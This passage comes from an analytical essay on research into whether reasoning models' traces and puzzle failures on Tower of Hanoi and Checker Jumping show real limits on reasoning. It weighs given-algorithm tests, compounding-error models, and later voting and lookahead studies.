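These experiments show that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, but Claude did not learn from deliberately swapped traces, so they don't show that its traces are meaningless. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He says that the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI released only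 a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers can't check his claim against the original trace.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives better support for taking at least part of a trace at face value. They cut traces off immediately after a candidate answer and made the model respond. Its final answer differed from that candidate less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because they used only traces that ended correctly and had given the right answer more than six times. Still, a model usually gives the answer it settles on in its trace.

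This is enough to justify recording when a correct list first appears, but not to support the conclusion that Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's lead authors, gave to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus quotes him as saying that, judging by the models' thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent". Marcus presents the Apple paper as support for Kambhampati's critique, but the two conflict here. If Kambhampati is right, illogical text in a trace is no better evidence of an illogical process than sensible text is of a logical one.

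## Giving the models the solution algorithm did not prevent collapse

A model can fail a puzzle because it doesn't know how to solve it or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a method it knows. To tell these apart, Shojaee and colleagues added a solution algorithm to the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. If the models had failed for lack of a method, they should now have solved larger puzzles, but accuracy on both puzzles collapsed at about the same size as before.

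The researchers found this surprising because following a given algorithm should take far less computation than solving a puzzle from scratch, which requires searching through possible moves and checking where they lead. They concluded that the models struggle both to find a strategy and to execute logical steps.

### The method in the prompt

For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included pseudocode for a procedure called Solve, which moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another. If n is 1, Solve moves the disk. Otherwise it calls itself to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and calls itself again to put the other disks on top. The prompt suggested using the pseudocode "as a scratchpad" and reminded the model to track which disk was on top of each peg.

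With three disks on peg 0, the procedure works like this:

1. Solve has to get the top two disks onto peg 1. It moves disk 1 to peg 2, disk 2 to peg 1 and disk 1 to peg 1.
2. It moves disk 3 to peg 2.
3. It has to get the two smaller disks from peg 1 to peg 2. It moves disk 1 to peg 0, disk 2 to peg 2 and disk 1 to peg 2.

Each call to Solve makes one move and leaves the rest to further calls, so ten disks take 1,023 calls. Up to ten of these can be unfinished at once. A computer running the algorithm automatically remembers where each one stopped, but the model had to keep track itself.

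Another well-known method avoids this bookkeeping. On odd-numbered moves, disk 1 goes to the next peg in a fixed cycle. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The next move depends only on the current position, the move number and whether N is odd or even. Shojaee and colleagues used only the recursive version, so the models may have failed partly because recursion is hard to follow in writing.

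### Where the first illegal move came

The simulator also recorded the position of the first illegal move in each answer, called the first failure move. In the main Tower of Hanoi tests, it was typically about move 100 with ten disks and about move 40 or 50 with eight disks, for which the paper gives both figures. With twelve disks, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues consider this inconsistent, because a model that gets through 100 moves of one puzzle should manage as many on a longer puzzle with the same method.

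The paper reports that models "sometimes" fail earlier on the larger puzzle, and chance could explain some of these cases. A model that gets 1 per cent of moves wrong will make its first mistake at about move 100 on average, but about 40 per cent of its attempts will fail within the first 50 moves. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if, over 25 attempts, the first mistake came at move 50 on average instead of move 100. A real drop could mean that the model had stopped following the method, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it looked for a shortcut with ten disks.

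The measure also misses legal moves that take a disk to the wrong peg, so a model may have departed from the correct solution well before its first illegal move.

### Whether the models already knew the method

Critics objected that putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt added little because the algorithm is so well known. The Apple paper's two-disk trace supports this objection. In it, Claude lists the same three steps, apparently from memory, and calls them "the standard algorithm".

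A small test by Lawsen also supports this. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that writing one doesn't test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They are right, but their reply also strengthens the objection. If the models had already learned the algorithm, the test only measured the effect of adding a copy to the prompt. Similar scores with and without that copy then tell us little about whether instructions help, though they do suggest that the original Tower of Hanoi failures were failures to execute the algorithm.

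The researchers also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could write complex code or coordinate tools. This argument is weaker, because a programmer doesn't need to run a program by hand to write it, and tools can take over much of the execution. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested models on 44 kinds of algorithmic task. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81 per cent for GPT-5 and 43.95 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

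To answer the objection about familiarity, "The Illusion of Thinking" repeated the algorithm test on Checker Jumping, which is less well known and needs fewer moves. The models again showed no meaningful improvement. The pseudocode in the prompt weakens this reply, because it describes a backtracking search instead of a solution. The search tries each legal slide or jump in turn, continues from the new position, and backtracks when it gets stuck, with no rule for which move to prefer.

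Even with two checkers a side, the search reaches a dead end after two moves. From `RR_BB`, it slides a red checker into the space, giving `R_RBB`, and then slides the other red checker up behind it, giving `_RRBB`. No checker can now move, so the search has to go back. With four a side, where the models collapsed, there are 630 ways to arrange the checkers and the space. The model still has to find the solution, although the paper describes this test as "requiring only execution". Its failure therefore doesn't show that it can't follow a solution.

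### Whether small errors explain the collapse

Compounding errors could also explain why giving the models the algorithm made no difference. The table shows the chance of a perfect Tower of Hanoi answer for more accurate models than the earlier calculation covered, again with a fixed, independent error rate per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
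| 4 | 15 | 86% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.1% | 2% | 66% |

"The Illusion of Thinking" found that accuracy collapsed at the same puzzle size whether or not the models were given the algorithm. This is what we would expect if the models already knew the algorithm and having a copy did not make their individual moves more accurate.

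The researchers answer with their temperature-zero run of DeepSeek-R1, but that only removed random sampling, and the model could still make errors. The short puzzles are better evidence against this explanation. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per move would solve four-a-side Checker Jumping, which takes 24 moves, 79 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would have to fall to 90 per cent per move for its success rate to drop to 8 per cent. Compounding errors can therefore account for the collapse on Tower of Hanoi, but on Checker Jumping the individual moves must also have been much harder for the models to get right.

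In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that the assumption of a fixed error rate fits long, repetitive tasks poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and that the model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy would therefore stay close to 100 per cent on short tasks and drop on longer ones.

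Raju and Netrapalli present a formula with two adjustable numbers as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. It matched most results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, including some where the prompt supplied an algorithm. The fit shows that gradually accumulating error can produce curves of this shape, but it doesn't establish the mechanism, because a different assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about as well.

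### How Marcus and Mowshowitz read the result

Iman Mirzadeh emphasised the algorithm test in his message to Marcus, writing that "all it has to do is follow the steps". Marcus thinks the paper supports an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but fail outside it. He concedes that many people would also fail with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably and that advanced AI should be at least as dependable.

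Tower of Hanoi is awkward evidence for the argument about training data because, as Marcus himself points out, code that solves it is available on the web. The result better supports his practical conclusion that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms where a good one exists.

Mowshowitz objects to calling a failure to list every step an inability to reason. He quotes Colin Fraser's opposing argument that the researchers gave the model the instructions, told it to do the steps, and "It can't do the steps." Mowshowitz replies that one failed test doesn't prove that a model can't do something, since the model may have had too few tokens or may not have tried. He accepts that failure is often evidence of inability, but thinks the strength of that evidence depends on the circumstances.

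A token shortage can't explain the failures at eight disks, but Fraser's conclusion is too broad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five disks, so it could follow a series of steps. Its inability to follow a longer series still needs explaining.

### Later tests that supply the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They tested execution with a task that needs almost no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model receives a list of words, looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total.

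When models had to answer immediately, with one word per turn, all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Errors also became more frequent as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers put mistakes into the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes the history contained, the more often the models were wrong at turn 100, and larger models were affected too.

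This doesn't readily explain Apple's results, because Qwen3's reasoning models did not become less accurate when their earlier answers were wrong. But that experiment covered only mistakes in previous turns, and the history left out the reasoning traces from those turns. A mistake within one long response could still make further mistakes more likely.

The researchers also measured how many words a reasoning model could process in a single response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, these results imply an accuracy per step of about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and about 99.95 per cent for Claude, a small difference that lets GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

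GPT-5's 2,176 steps are more than twice the number of moves needed for ten disks, but the tasks are not equivalent. A model can add numbers in groups or in any order, whereas each Tower of Hanoi move depends on the position left by the earlier moves.

The number of rules to choose from in each state also matters. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gave models the complete rules of a finite-state machine, in which the current state and the next action determine the new state. With two states and 40 possible actions in each, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only about half the time after 50 steps. With 40 states and two actions in each, which also makes 80 rules, it was always right.

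Newer models still fail on long tasks. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures and reports that failures often coincided with skipped steps, missing answers and inconsistent tracking of intermediate values. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, such as Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent once the puzzles exceeded a certain size.

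Utsho and colleagues argue that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were genuinely reasoning algorithmically, while an abrupt fall points to pattern matching. But the compounding-error formula they give for Tower of Hanoi predicts an abrupt fall even if the model reasons the same way at every puzzle size.

### One response or many calls

No one appears to have repeated Apple's algorithm test on the models of late 2026. The closest study is *LEAD* (2026), by Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé of Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. They gave models a rule for choosing the next move from the current position. For Tower of Hanoi, they used the method that moves disk 1 in a cycle. For Checker Jumping, the rule was to make any legal move that doesn't create one of three blocked patterns. One of these patterns is a space followed by two red checkers that haven't reached their final places,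 so the rule prevents the dead end `_RRBB`.

One experiment compared asking for the whole solution in one response with asking for one move per call, giving the model only the current position each time. One move per call generally worked better. On Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any move. On Checker Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but at the larger sizes o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

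These errors mostly came from writing out the new board. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave a red checker out of a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Apple's test required only a list of moves, so the models it tested didn't have to write out the board in their answers.

If errors are rare and vary from call to call, voting can remove them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) used a small standard model, gpt-4.1-mini, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call, discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and took a vote on each move.

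Voting doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, as happened on the hardest Checker Jumping moves. Pushkin and Abbé therefore added a lookahead step. When calls disagreed, the model wrote out eight moves from the current position and eight from the previous one. The system rejected any sequence that contradicted the moves already made, and repeated the process until one answer led by three votes.

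With twelve checkers a side, o4-mini solved no puzzles using single calls, 16 per cent with voting and 56 per cent with lookahead. With thirteen a side, which takes 195 moves, it solved 76 per cent with lookahead. GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent with seventeen a side, which takes 323 moves. For that size, the researchers had to increase the number of first-round votes because the calls too often gave the same wrong answer.

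In these systems, a program outside the model stores the position, sends each request and counts the votes. In Apple's test, the model had to do all the record-keeping itself, and the Claude and DeepSeek models were limited to 64,000 tokens for the whole response. With lookahead, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution on puzzles with thirteen checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 used about 43.5 million on puzzles with seventeen.
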